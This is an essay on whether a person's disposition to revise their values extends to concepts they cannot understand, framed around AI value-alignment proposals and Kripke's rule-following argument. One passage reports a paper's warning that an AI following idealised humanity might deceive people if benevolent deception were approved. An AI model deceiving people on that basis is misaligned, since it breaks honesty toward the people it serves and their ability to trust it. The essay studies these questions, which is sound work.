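# Whether a person's disposition to revise their judgements extends to concepts they cannot understand

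## What it means to consult a person's disposition to revise

Some proposals for advanced AI would have the system act on the judgements a person would reach after learning more, instead of the ones they hold today. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Paul Christiano published a more formal one, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), but said he did not think it was an adequate solution.

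Both proposals rely on the ordinary fact that people tend to change their minds in particular ways when they learn particular things. But a very capable AI might describe the world in concepts that no human can understand. A person has no way to learn facts stated in those concepts, so it is unclear what their tendency to change their mind implies about a situation described that way.

### Dispositions in glass and in people

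A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input. A wine glass, for example, tends to break when struck. Philosophers call the striking the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation. On the simplest account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. People have dispositions too. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) discusses both a fragile glass and an irascible man, who would become angry if someone provoked him.

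A disposition is a fact about an object as it is now, even though the behaviour that defines it may never occur. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, mentions a vase that would break under a blow but is destroyed by melting instead. The vase was fragile even though it never broke.

Most philosophers who write about the simple formula think it is false, for reasons that apply to people as well as to glass. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive the blow, yet it still seems fragile, because the packing masks the disposition without removing it. Other objects gain or lose a disposition during the test. The standard example is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Current flows when the wire is touched, even though the untouched wire is dead. Lewis's revised formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy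 presents it, also requires the object to keep, for long enough, the inner property that produces the response. This solves the problem with the wire but not the one with the packing.

A revision disposition is a person's tendency to change their judgements in particular ways when they learn or consider particular things. Suppose Alfred has a new puppy, Doggo, and wants it to be happy. Unknown to Alfred, Doggo is a simple robot made by aliens and has no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. The input is the fact about Doggo, the response is the change in what Alfred cares about, and the conditions include Alfred believing the fact and thinking clearly about it. Alfred already has this disposition, even though he doesn't suspect that Doggo is a robot.

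*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reviews psychological work in which people often fail to update on new information, or update in small steps, and discount messages that go against their attitudes. How far they move depends partly on how credible they find the source. If a stranger knocked on the door and told Alfred that his dog was a machine, Alfred might well close the door. What he would do if someone told him can therefore differ from what he would want if he knew. The proposals for AI mostly aim at what he would want if he knew, which requires someone to decide that his stubbornness masks his disposition to revise and is not part of it.

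### Why an AI would consult a model of a person

In Yudkowsky's introductory example, Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is to take box A, in an obvious sense he wants box B, because he is only after the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this underlying want Fred's volition.

A human helper could open the boxes and let Fred look. But an AI that makes thousands of choices, many about things that have not happened yet, cannot ask Fred about each one, so it needs a substitute for him. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might work from a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind, together with whatever else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is. The modelled person is the simulation or prediction that the AI consults instead of the real person.

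In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay hosted on Arbital, Christiano supposes that some function assigns a value to every possible world in line with his preferences, but admits that he has no idea how to write it down. So he defines the value of a world indirectly, as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. An AI that doesn't know how that reflection would end can estimate the result and weigh the possibilities, as it would with any other uncertain quantity.

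Crude modelled persons, which researchers call digital twins, already exist. They are built from one individual's real answers and meant to answer new questions as that individual would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cautions that every twin loses information by design, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 American adults a two-hour interview and a battery of surveys, then had a language model answer held-out questions in each person's place. In the 2026 version of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers on a standard social survey. When asked again two weeks later, the people matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. The two figures are close, but the interviews and surveys did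 not improve predictions of choices in games played for money.

Predicting what someone thinks is easier than predicting how they would change their mind. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately on 54 people, with questions about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. One question asked how a person's opinion of surveillance cameras would change if the footage were kept for only two days. On present beliefs, the best system scored about 78%, compared with 85% for people retested after two weeks. On changes of belief, the best model scored 68.6%, compared with 85.7% for people retested, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 58.2%. The models were reasonably good at predicting the direction of a change when there was one, but they mostly went wrong in predicting whether the person's opinion would change at all.

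Only 13 people supplied the retest figures, and the models date from 2025, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. But *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) also found that today's models are poor at predicting revision. Its experimenters recorded how people's beliefs changed after reading comments from an online debating forum, and compared each person with a model given that person's demographic and personality data. The models changed their answers more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. Li and colleagues had found models too reluctant to change, so the two studies differ on the direction of the error. Both used questions that everyone involved could understand.

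### Storing verdicts and storing dispositions

A value target is whatever an AI's designers build it to consult when it works out what it should bring about. The target could consist of a person's verdicts, meaning their judgements on described situations. Alfred's record might list an afternoon in the park for Doggo as good and a day alone in the flat as bad. If the AI then discovers the circuit board and learns that Doggo is a robot, the record stays the same, so the AI keeps arranging afternoons in the park for Doggo.

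The other option is to store the disposition. Li and colleagues write *b* for a person's present beliefs, *e* for a piece of evidence and *U* for the rule by which the person updates, so that the new beliefs are *U*(*b*, *e*). A designer who stores verdicts keeps only *b*, while one who stores the disposition also keeps *U*. When the AI then learns what Doggo is, it can enter that fact as *e* and work out what Alfred would then care about. It can do the same with facts that nobody had thought of when the system was built.

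Yudkowsky wants moral change to count as well. Many people once thought slavery was normal and harmless, and he sees no reason to think that moral discoveries of this kind have ended. Later generations may be horrified, for example, that we kept chimpanzees in cages or sent children to school. An AI built around a fixed list of principles would preserve the errors of whoever wrote the list.

Fixed content has the advantage that people can inspect it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the move from people's actual preferences to an idealised target, but objects that coherent extrapolated volition requires someone to solve the whole problem of extrapolation first. The paper proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. On honesty, it warns that an AI following idealised humanity would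 deceive if idealised humanity turned out to approve of some benevolent deception. A stored disposition can lead to conclusions its owner would reject today. That risk comes with letting the disposition respond to new information, and it seems worth accepting in a case like Alfred's.

### Concepts a person does not have

Alfred can revise his judgement because he understands the new fact, which involves concepts he already has: robot and consciousness. A mind's ontology is the stock of concepts it uses to describe the world, and sometimes a discovery shows that the ontology itself needs replacing.

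De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an artificial agent whose model of the world changes from classical to quantum physics. The agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. In a quantum description, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not mention them at all, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

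Humans went through the same change of physics and mostly coped. Physicists learned the new concepts, and people went on wanting ordinary things such as a warm house. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) plausibly explains this by suggesting that people never translated their values into the new terms. They kept their values attached to an everyday picture of the world, made up of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and added some rules for using the new physics where it helped. Dai doubts that this would work in a future where people have many copies or merge into group minds, because the everyday concepts of a self and of other people would then be in doubt themselves. The quantum case therefore shows that people can follow a deep change of concepts, but not that they can carry their values across one, since they never had to.

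Quantum physics was at least something humans could learn. Concepts can be beyond a person for several reasons, and the mildest is that nobody has taught them. Yudkowsky brings Fred back as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of intensive schooling to answer, and he might need to become smarter too. But Fred as he is now already has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

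Some concepts are too large for a human memory or a human lifespan. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the example of reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recollection and understanding. An educated reader could understand almost any one of the books, but seven or eight decades are not enough to read them all, and no human memory could hold them. A concept could be too large in the same way if grasping it meant keeping a library's worth of material in mind at once. Christiano's definition faces a similar obstacle because a possible world is an enormous object. He concedes that people might have to think for so long to evaluate one that they would become very different people.

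There may also be concepts that a person's mind cannot represent at all. Bostrom's example is the chimpanzee, which lacks the mental equipment to understand human ambitions, philosophies or the complexities of human society, and more time or lessons would not help. He sees no reason to think that human minds are free of such limits. He argues by analogy, and concludes only that humans may lack the capacity to understand the concerns of much more capable minds.

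Bostrom's other illustration, a sphere in 200 dimensions, is harder to classify. Nobody can picture one, but anyone who remembers some school algebra can define it as the set of points whose 200 coordinates, squared and added together, equal a fixed number, and can check whether a given point lies on it. Bostrom says he is not assuming that there are concepts no finite sentence of human language could express. The limit he has in mind is a shortage of brainpower. On that reading, the sphere and the library are more alike than they first appear, and it remains open whether any concept is strictly impossible for a human mind to represent, as opposed to impossible to picture or to hold all at once.

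An out-of-reach concept is one that a person cannot understand with the mind they have. This includes concepts that are too large for them and concepts they cannot represent, but not concepts they could be taught.

### Informing and enhancing

Informing a person gives them new information without changing their mental capacities, while enhancing a person changes capacities such as memory or reasoning. Yudkowsky's formula for extrapolation includes both. It concerns what people would wish if they "knew more", which covers the case of Fred and the diamond, and if they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky deliberately stretches to include thinking smarter with more neurons or more computing power.

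The boundary is not sharp. In one of his cases, a person plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see a neater way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra week adds neither facts about the world nor neurons. Education is also hard to classify, since it often makes people better at reasoning. Bostrom observes that schooling can transform someone's intellectual life without anyone regarding this as the end of the original person. He expects the same of moderate enhancements, at least if the person keeps their most important memories, activities and feelings.

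Information alone is not enough for out-of-reach concepts, though. An AI could simulate a reader for ten thousand years to get around the limit of a human lifespan, but a reader with an ordinary memory would forget the first shelves of the library long before reaching the last, so someone would have to enlarge that memory. A mind that cannot represent a concept would need new cognitive machinery, and it is unclear what that would be.

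Telling Alfred about Doggo doesn't change whatever in him produces his response, so the response reveals a disposition he already had. Enhancing Alfred may change that part of him. By Lewis's standard, the enhanced Alfred's answer would reveal the present Alfred's disposition only if that part stayed intact. Otherwise the answer is like the current in the dead wire, which was absent until the test began.

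A concept that a person cannot yet understand raises two questions. The first is whether the person's present disposition covers it. Bostrom thinks that something nobody can yet appreciate could already be a value for people because of the dispositions they have now, but according to an argument adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke, the disposition is undefined for such inputs. The second is whose answer it is if the person has to be enhanced before they can give one.

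## The argument that the disposition is undefined

A partial function is a rule that gives an output for some inputs and none for others. Division is partial because six divided by zero, for example, has no value. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats the question "What is right?" as asking what a logical function would return when applied to the different ways the world could be. The argument adapted from Kripke is that a person's disposition supplies only part of such a function. It covers only the situations the person can understand, but an AI also has to act in the others.

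The argument has five premises:

1. A person gives verdicts only on situations whose descriptions they can understand.
2. An advanced AI will sometimes have to choose between outcomes that differ in ways only an out-of-reach concept captures.
3. To choose on the person's behalf, the AI needs an extension, meaning a rule that gives verdicts on new cases and agrees with the person's verdicts on the cases they can judge.
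4. Many extensions agree with every verdict the person would give, and they disagree about the new outcomes.
5. Nothing in the person's disposition favours one of these extensions over the others.

If all five are true, the disposition does not determine what the AI should do in those cases, and whatever it does has some other basis.

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that the need for an extension grows with what a system can do. A system that only picks the next song needs information about how a person values songs, while one with more than human abilities needs information about how they value far-fetched catastrophes. The values a person can communicate are only a subset of the values they have, so an AI could match all of those and still be wrong about the rest.

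De Font-Reaulx assumes that people already have valuations of outcomes they have not encountered, and that one can be wrong about these valuations. He defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. In this sense, someone who has never found a scorpion in their bedroom already has a view on finding one. But if an outcome involves a concept the person cannot understand, they could encounter it and still be unable to judge it, so the definition may not give them a valuation of it.

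### Four features and 256 extensions

Suppose Nadia judges situations as good or bad by three yes/no features: whether everyone involved is free of pain, whether they agreed to take part, and whether they know what is going on. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions. Nadia calls a situation good when at least two of the features are present, so she judges four of the eight good and the other four bad.

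An AI with a better model of the world describes situations using a fourth feature, Q. Nadia cannot represent Q, and it was absent from every situation that she or anyone else has encountered. Adding Q doubles the number of descriptions to 16. Nadia's verdicts cover the eight without Q. Each of the other eight could be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign verdicts to them, and all 256 are consistent with Nadia's verdicts.

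On one of these extensions, Q makes no difference. On another, every situation with Q is bad. On a third, Q reverses Nadia's usual verdict, and on a fourth, a situation with Q is good only if it has all three other features.

nanoHUB's *Is Learning Feasible?*, a university lecture on machine learning, uses the same arithmetic. Its example has three yes/no features, which give eight possible inputs and 256 possible functions. A learner who has seen the right output for six of the inputs is left with four functions that fit. Nadia's case is worse in one respect. The lecture's missing inputs could be any two of the eight, but the inputs missing from Nadia's record all have Q, and nothing in the record does.

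Anyone who concludes that Nadia's verdicts hold with or without Q, because they never mentioned it, is choosing the extension that ignores Q. In machine learning, the basis for such a choice is called a bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of the field, quote a 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term isn't a criticism, since a learner with no bias could never go beyond its examples. Ignoring Q might be the best bias available, but Nadia's eight verdicts don't support that extension over the other 255.

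The case of Alfred and his robot puppy, Doggo, shows how ignoring a feature can go wrong. Every dog Alfred had met before Doggo was conscious, so his judgements about what was good for dogs would have been the same whether he cared about consciousness or only about wagging tails. If Alfred had lacked the concept of consciousness, an AI that ignored consciousness on his behalf would have kept arranging afternoons in the park for a robot that isn't conscious. The actual Alfred can tell us that this is a mistake because he has the concept, but Nadia can't understand Q, so she can't tell us whether ignoring it is a mistake.

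The count of 256 does exaggerate the difficulty if Q matters mainly through its effects. De Font-Reaulx argues that most of what people value, they value for the sake of something else, and proposes a formula:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Here V(*o*) is the total value of an outcome *o* to a person, r(*o*) is its value in itself, and each Impact term is how much *o* changes expected value by changing the chance of another outcome *x*ᵢ. A flu vaccination might have no value in itself and be valuable only because it lowers the chance of flu. Considering such effects is also how we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

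If Q tended to make people ill, an AI could work out much of what Nadia would want without her understanding Q. It would have to use its own estimates of Q's effects, because de Font-Reaulx's formula uses the person's expectations and Nadia has none about Q. The AI would still need to know r(Q), the value of Q in itself, and whether Q changes how much the other features matter. This is less missing information than there first seemed to be, but the formula cannot supply it because it takes r as given.

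### Addition and quaddition

Kripke published the original argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule. Suppose Nadia has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

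- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are smaller than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, Nadia should have answered 5. Kripke concedes that the suggestion is "absolutely wild", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports. But every sum she has done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition, so her past answers don't refute it.

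Nadia could reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. This rules out quaddition as the sceptic first defined it. Kripke answers that a person's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for any human mind to take in. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* quotes his description of how he might respond to such a number: "I may shrug my shoulders for lack of comprehension". He adds that he might even die of old age before the questioner finishes.

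So the sceptic redefines quaddition to agree with addition on every pair of numbers small enough for Nadia to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for every larger pair. The two functions now agree on every sum she could do, as well as every sum she has done, so no answer she would ever give favours one over the other. Infinitely many other functions fit her answers just as well.

Kripke also considers what would happen if Nadia had extra brain matter or a much longer life. He replies that nobody knows what she would say then. She might go insane, or she might stay sane and give answers that follow addition for a while and then depart from it. We could rule this out by assuming that she would carry out her original intention to add, but the sceptic was asking whether she ever intended to add rather than quadd.

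*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) extends the argument beyond arithmetic to the word "horse". Nobody can have a disposition to call all horses "horse", because some are too far away or too long dead for anyone to come across. On this argument, a person's dispositions therefore don't determine whether the word means *horse* or *nearby horse*. Boghossian doubts that Kripke proved his case, since people might have dispositions that would appear only in ideal conditions.

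A computer system's answers can match addition over one range of sums but not outside it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested language models on sums longer than those in their training. The models were almost always right on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond those lengths. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. We can infer little about human dispositions from this result, but it does show that near-perfect answers in one range are weak evidence about answers outside it. The researchers could measure the failure only because everyone agrees on the answers to the longer sums, and nobody has a comparable set of answers for Q.

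### From adding to valuing

The case of values has the same basic structure as the case of sums. Nadia has a limited set of verdicts, some real situations fall outside that set, and rival rules fit every verdict in it.

In some ways valuing is a harder case than addition. A very long number uses the same ten digits as a short one, and adding column by column works at any length, so it is natural to say that Nadia's ordinary method already covers the long sums, as the philosopher Simon Blackburn said in reply to Kripke. But Q isn't more of something she already handles, and she has no method to repeat. The parallel with addition is closer for concepts that are merely too large for her, such as the contents of an entire library, since she could judge any of the parts.

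The two cases lead to different conclusions. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* presents Kripke's reasoning as a reductio, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. Nadia means addition by "plus". If meaning addition consisted in being disposed to give the right answer to every sum, she would not mean it, because she has no disposition to answer the enormous ones. This reasoning holds fixed that she means something definite, and so concludes that the dispositional theory of meaning must be wrong.

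Anyone who wants to conclude that Nadia's *values* leave Q open has to keep the idea that her values consist in her dispositions, and give up the definite answer instead. That requires the extra premise that there is nothing more to what a person values than what they are disposed to judge.

Few people would accept the equivalent premise about addition. Two enormous numbers have a sum whether or not anyone can compute it, and Kripke's sceptic doesn't deny this. The claim that there are similar facts about values is much more controversial. Someone who believes in moral facts that hold whatever people think could say that situations with Q are good or bad anyway, and that Nadia, who wants to do what is right, already has a stake in which they are.

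Without the extra premise, the five numbered premises still support the narrower conclusion that a designer who stores only Nadia's disposition has not given the AI a verdict on Q.

Nadia might begin a sentence that way if someone asked her about Q, but she could not finish it. That is already a problem for any proposal that relies on the disposition alone.

An AI might not be able to close the gap by translating Q into concepts Nadia has, for instance by working out whether Q counts as a kind of pain. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* discusses a plan to teach an AI human concepts through purely factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and to leave the value judgements to people. It argues that people change their concepts in strange enough situations, and that how they change them depends on what they value. This seems right for a case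 like Wei Dai's, in which people have many copies, because whether a copy of a person counts as that person depends partly on what we care about in people. Similarly, whether "pain" should be extended to cover Q may depend on how much Nadia cares about Q, which is what the AI was trying to find out.

### Reactions and judgements

One objection is that the function isn't partial. If the AI shows Nadia a description of a situation with Q, in whatever notation the AI uses, her brain will do something. She might frown, say "bad" to make the AI stop, fall asleep, or shrug, as in Kripke's example. Every input therefore has an output, and an AI with a good enough model of her brain could predict it.

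This is true of reactions, but the AI needs judgements. A judgement is about the situation, and it can be correct or mistaken. Blackburn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that this kind of correctness separates the use of words from "mere noise". Boghossian's example is a person who, on a dark night, would call a horsey-looking cow a horse. If whatever people were disposed to say counted as right, "horse" would mean *horse or cow*, and nobody could misapply the word. So even with familiar concepts, we can't infer a person's judgement from their reaction alone.

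If Nadia's answer changes from "bad" to "good" when the AI rewrites the description in a different notation or halves its length, then she was reacting to the notation or the length, not to Q. An AI that accepted such reactions as verdicts could get either verdict by choosing how to write the description.

The line between judging Q and merely reacting to it is not sharp, however. Q might give Nadia a headache, and her reaction would then track Q reliably even though she understood nothing about it. It seems more natural to say that she is judging the headache. But Boghossian points out that a dispositional theory must pick out the correct dispositions without already assuming what the person means, and he notes that Kripke doubted this could be done. Answering the objection by appealing to judgement relies on a distinction that people apply well enough in practice but that philosophers have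 had great trouble defining.

### Asking someone else

Nadia could also say, "I can't judge this. Ask someone I trust." This is a considered response, and people defer to doctors and mechanics in this way every day. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* includes deference in its account of meaning, proposing that for many technical words, an ordinary speaker means whatever the relevant experts mean. If deferring is part of Nadia's disposition, the disposition does have an output for Q.

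But the output is the name of a judge, and the AI has no verdict until that judge provides one. If no human can understand Q, any person Nadia names will also have to name someone else. Eventually someone names a mind that can represent Q, perhaps the AI itself.

Choosing that mind over another is the same problem as choosing an extension. For each of the 256 extensions, we can imagine a judge who follows it. All 256 judges agree with Nadia on every situation she can check, so she would find no mistakes in any of their records. She may have other reasons to trust a judge, such as honesty or patience, but several honest and patient judges could still differ about Q.

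Deferring works better when there is already a fact to find out. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) discusses Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know how much she would value it, and Paul argues that choosing to become a parent is similar. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) replies that people can estimate the value of such experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes their example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience that they can't describe, which seems reason enough to look.

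Paul objects that an authentic choice has to rest on the chooser's own valuation, which other people's testimony can't supply. Still, there is presumably a fact about how the chooser would respond to the box, and the witnesses' reports are evidence of it because their brains are much like the chooser's. If Nadia could never judge Q with the mind she has, there is no such fact about her, and the trusted judge would be making the decision for her.

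Kripke's own solution, as Barman and colleagues describe it, is that a way of continuing a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. That practice might supply the missing ground, but no community has ever encountered Q, so none has corrected anyone about it.

Deference can still have value. Nadia might be happy for a particular judge to decide, and an AI could respect that. She would then have judged who should decide about Q, but not Q itself.

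### Undefined is not zero

Having no verdict on Q is different from judging that Q doesn't matter, just as six divided by zero is undefined rather than zero. Indifference is itself a judgement. Someone who is indifferent between two jams has compared them and wouldn't mind getting either one. Nadia has never compared a situation with Q to one without it, so an AI that treats her as indifferent has picked the extension that ignores Q. If it instead treats everything with Q as worthless, it has picked an extension on which no situation with Q is good.

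It also doesn't follow that the 256 extensions are equally reasonable just because they fit Nadia's verdicts equally well. If a designer had the AI treat them as equally likely and average over them, which sounds like a fair way to handle ignorance, the AI would give each of the eight open descriptions an even chance of being good, because each is good on exactly 128 of the extensions. It would then have no reason to prefer a situation with Q in which people are comfortable, willing and well informed to one with Q in which they are in agony, coerced and deceived.

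Nadia would surely object to that. If so, she expects agony and deceit to still count against a situation even when it contains something she can't understand. Defenders of the argument have to say that this expectation is another bias rather than part of the disposition she already has.

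## The view that present dispositions already settle the answer

Nadia expects that agony and deceit would still count against a situation with Q. That expectation could be part of her present disposition if dispositions can cover cases a person could never respond to. Several philosophers have argued that they can. They were answering Kripke, so most of them wrote about what people mean by "plus", not what they value. But if Nadia's disposition to add covers sums she could never finish, her disposition to judge might cover situations she could never understand.

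### A glass on Alpha Centauri

In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn argued that a finite object can have dispositions without limit, because a wine glass would break if someone struck it at different points and angles against any of an endless variety of surfaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a glass that is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, the star system nearest to the Sun, even though it would decay long before it got there.

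Blackburn thinks a disposition to add is similar. Nadia adds column by column and carries a one when needed. If someone gave her two numbers with a trillion digits each, she would die before she finished, but each step would be of a kind she already performs. For Blackburn, the answer that counts is "the one that would be given by reiterating procedures" she is disposed to use.

One objection is that using a procedure is itself following a rule. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that Nadia follows the rule for addition rather than quaddition, and her steps on short sums fit both. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain all meaning in terms of dispositions. It matters less to someone designing an AI, who can assume that Nadia means addition and ask only how far her judgements extend.

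Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, makes an objection that matters to both. A glass on Alpha Centauri would still have the same physical structure, but a Nadia who could take in any number, however long, would not be much like Nadia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that she would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she now has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian's own example is a Volkswagen Golf, which can't overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley when both are at full speed. It could if it were as powerful as a Ferrari, but we can't infer from that what the Golf is disposed to do.

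Boghossian accepts some appeals to better conditions. Nadia may add more accurately when she is sober, well rested and somewhere quiet, and he accepts that she already has those dispositions. In such cases we change her circumstances and keep her mental powers more or less fixed. This is close to the distinction between informing a person and enhancing them. Alfred needs only to learn a fact to stop caring about Doggo's happiness, so he already has the disposition to stop, whereas Nadia does not already have a disposition that she would show only after someone rebuilt her mind to represent Q.

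*Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (Guardo 2012) separates a disposition that a person has now, to respond in a certain way if conditions were ideal, from a disposition that the person would acquire if conditions were ideal. The two are easy to confuse because the same words can describe both. Guardo gives the example of an old radio that is switched off and tuned to one station. He thinks the radio is not disposed to receive a different station if someone switched it on in ideal conditions, but it would count as having that disposition if we included the right tuning among the ideal conditions.

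If we can move whatever an object lacks into the description of the conditions, then every object has every disposition. The radio example illustrates this danger, though imperfectly, since anyone can turn a dial and many people would say that the radio can receive both stations.

### Limits that belong to the person

Another reply to Kripke is that a disposition can be masked, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil argued in *Rules and Powers* (1998) that a person who has mastered addition has a disposition that is "ready to go" for numbers of any size. Limits on which numbers the person can consider stop the disposition from showing but don't remove it. If they are right, Nadia's inability to understand Q might also mask a disposition she already has.

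Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that packing is outside the glass, whereas a person's memory and lifespan belong to the person. They compare Joon, who is lactose intolerant, with Jim, who isn't. Jim's body makes lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Joon's doesn't, so he sometimes stirs lactase into his drink. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance without removing it. Jim's own lactase does the same job, but nobody would say that it masks an intolerance in him.

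An interfering factor inside a person may sometimes count as a mask if it is temporary. The philosopher Michael Fara gives the example of someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons but has just drunk a glass of milk, which protects them for a while. Fara thinks they still have the disposition to get a stomach ache, but would lose it if an operation permanently changed their digestion. Handfield and Bird have some doubts about the milk example, but they are willing to accept the refinement, which means that a drunk person may keep the disposition to add. But everyone is permanently unable to write out a number with ten billion digits, so they conclude that nobody has a disposition to add numbers that long.

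By this standard, Nadia has no hidden disposition towards Q, because her inability to represent it is internal and permanent. If nobody has taught her a concept, however, some lessons would remove the obstacle, so her ignorance seems closer to the milk case than to the operation case.

Martin and Heil could answer that the disposition belongs to one part of a person and the limits to another. Handfield and Bird consider a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. We might say that its processor would add numbers of any length if someone attached a larger display and more memory. Perhaps some part of Nadia's brain contains the rule for adding, and other parts limit the numbers that reach it.

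Handfield and Bird think this idea may be worth developing but doesn't yet work. The part of the brain that adds is made of tissue that decays, and without any memory it might be able to add only single digits. Defenders of the idea also have to explain why the processor alone, rather than the processor together with its small memory, determines what the calculator is disposed to do. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem, and allow that neuropsychology, or an account of how the brain evolved, may one day solve it.

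Boghossian is less hopeful. He describes a wire that passes on each pulse of current it receives, until it fails after the 57th. We would naturally say the wire was copying its input and then broke, but an engineer who wanted a device that stops after 57 pulses would say it worked perfectly. On Boghossian's account, the designer's intentions settle which description is right, and the physics of the wire doesn't. Nadia has no designer, and evolution is a poor substitute, because there was no selection pressure to favour one response over another to numbers that no human could reach. The same seems true of Q, which none of her ancestors encountered.

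### Idealisation in physics and psychology

Jerry Fodor answered Kripke in *A Theory of Content* (1990) by comparing psychology with physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, and nobody could say everything that would be true in a world that had one, but physicists accept the law anyway. Fodor thinks psychology can have laws of this kind. One might be that people with unlimited memory would give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke had objected that a person with extra brain matter might go insane. Fodor thinks this is no more of a problem than the fact that real molecules take up space, because we set such complications aside when we state the law.

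Boghossian agrees with part of this. Nobody knows what Nadia would say if her brain were much larger, but he points out that our ignorance shows only that we can't yet assert that she would give the sum, not that she wouldn't.

In *Fodor v. Kripke* (2005), Martin Kusch opposed Fodor's use of idealisation. A central difficulty for any argument like Fodor's is saying which idealisations are legitimate. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, warns that every claim about a disposition is true under some ideal conditions, so a theory that relies on such conditions needs to limit them. For example, we can imagine that Nadia, given unlimited memory, would add faithfully forever, or that she would get bored after a million digits and answer 5.

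In physics there is evidence to guide the choice. Real gases follow the ideal gas law more closely as their pressure falls, so the ideal gas is the end point of a measurable trend. Similarly, people with pencil, paper and plenty of time can correctly add much longer numbers than they can in their heads, so the idealised adder looks like a reasonable continuation. But if Nadia can't represent Q at all, no trend of this kind leads to a verdict on it, because a slightly better memory wouldn't bring her slightly closer. Fodor's argument therefore seems to help with concepts that are merely too large for a person, but not with concepts the person's mind has no means of representing.

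### Sums made of small steps

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) is the most developed recent defence of the dispositional theory. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains that Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition:

- A *simple* disposition produces the answer directly, as when Nadia says that 3 + 4 is 7.
- A *complex* disposition produces it through steps. Nadia can't see at a glance what 1,091 + 2,906 comes to, but she would reach 3,997 by adding the columns.
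- A *composite* disposition is a set of linked dispositions whose outputs would together make up the answer, even if the person could never carry out all of them.

The last kind deals with the enormous sums. Guardo imagines an adder so slow that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column. He is already disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column. The same is true of every other column, and the digits from all the columns make up the correct answer.

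This improves on Blackburn's argument because it doesn't depend on what anyone would do with a larger brain or a longer life. Each step is one the person could take today. Guardo thinks Warren's theory fails for other reasons but calls this part of it promising.

Warren also has to deal with mistakes, since Nadia sometimes forgets to carry. He counts only the answers she would give in the great majority of normal situations, in which nothing interferes with her thinking. An answer must also be stable, meaning that as she repeats the sum, the proportion of answers that differ from it approaches zero.

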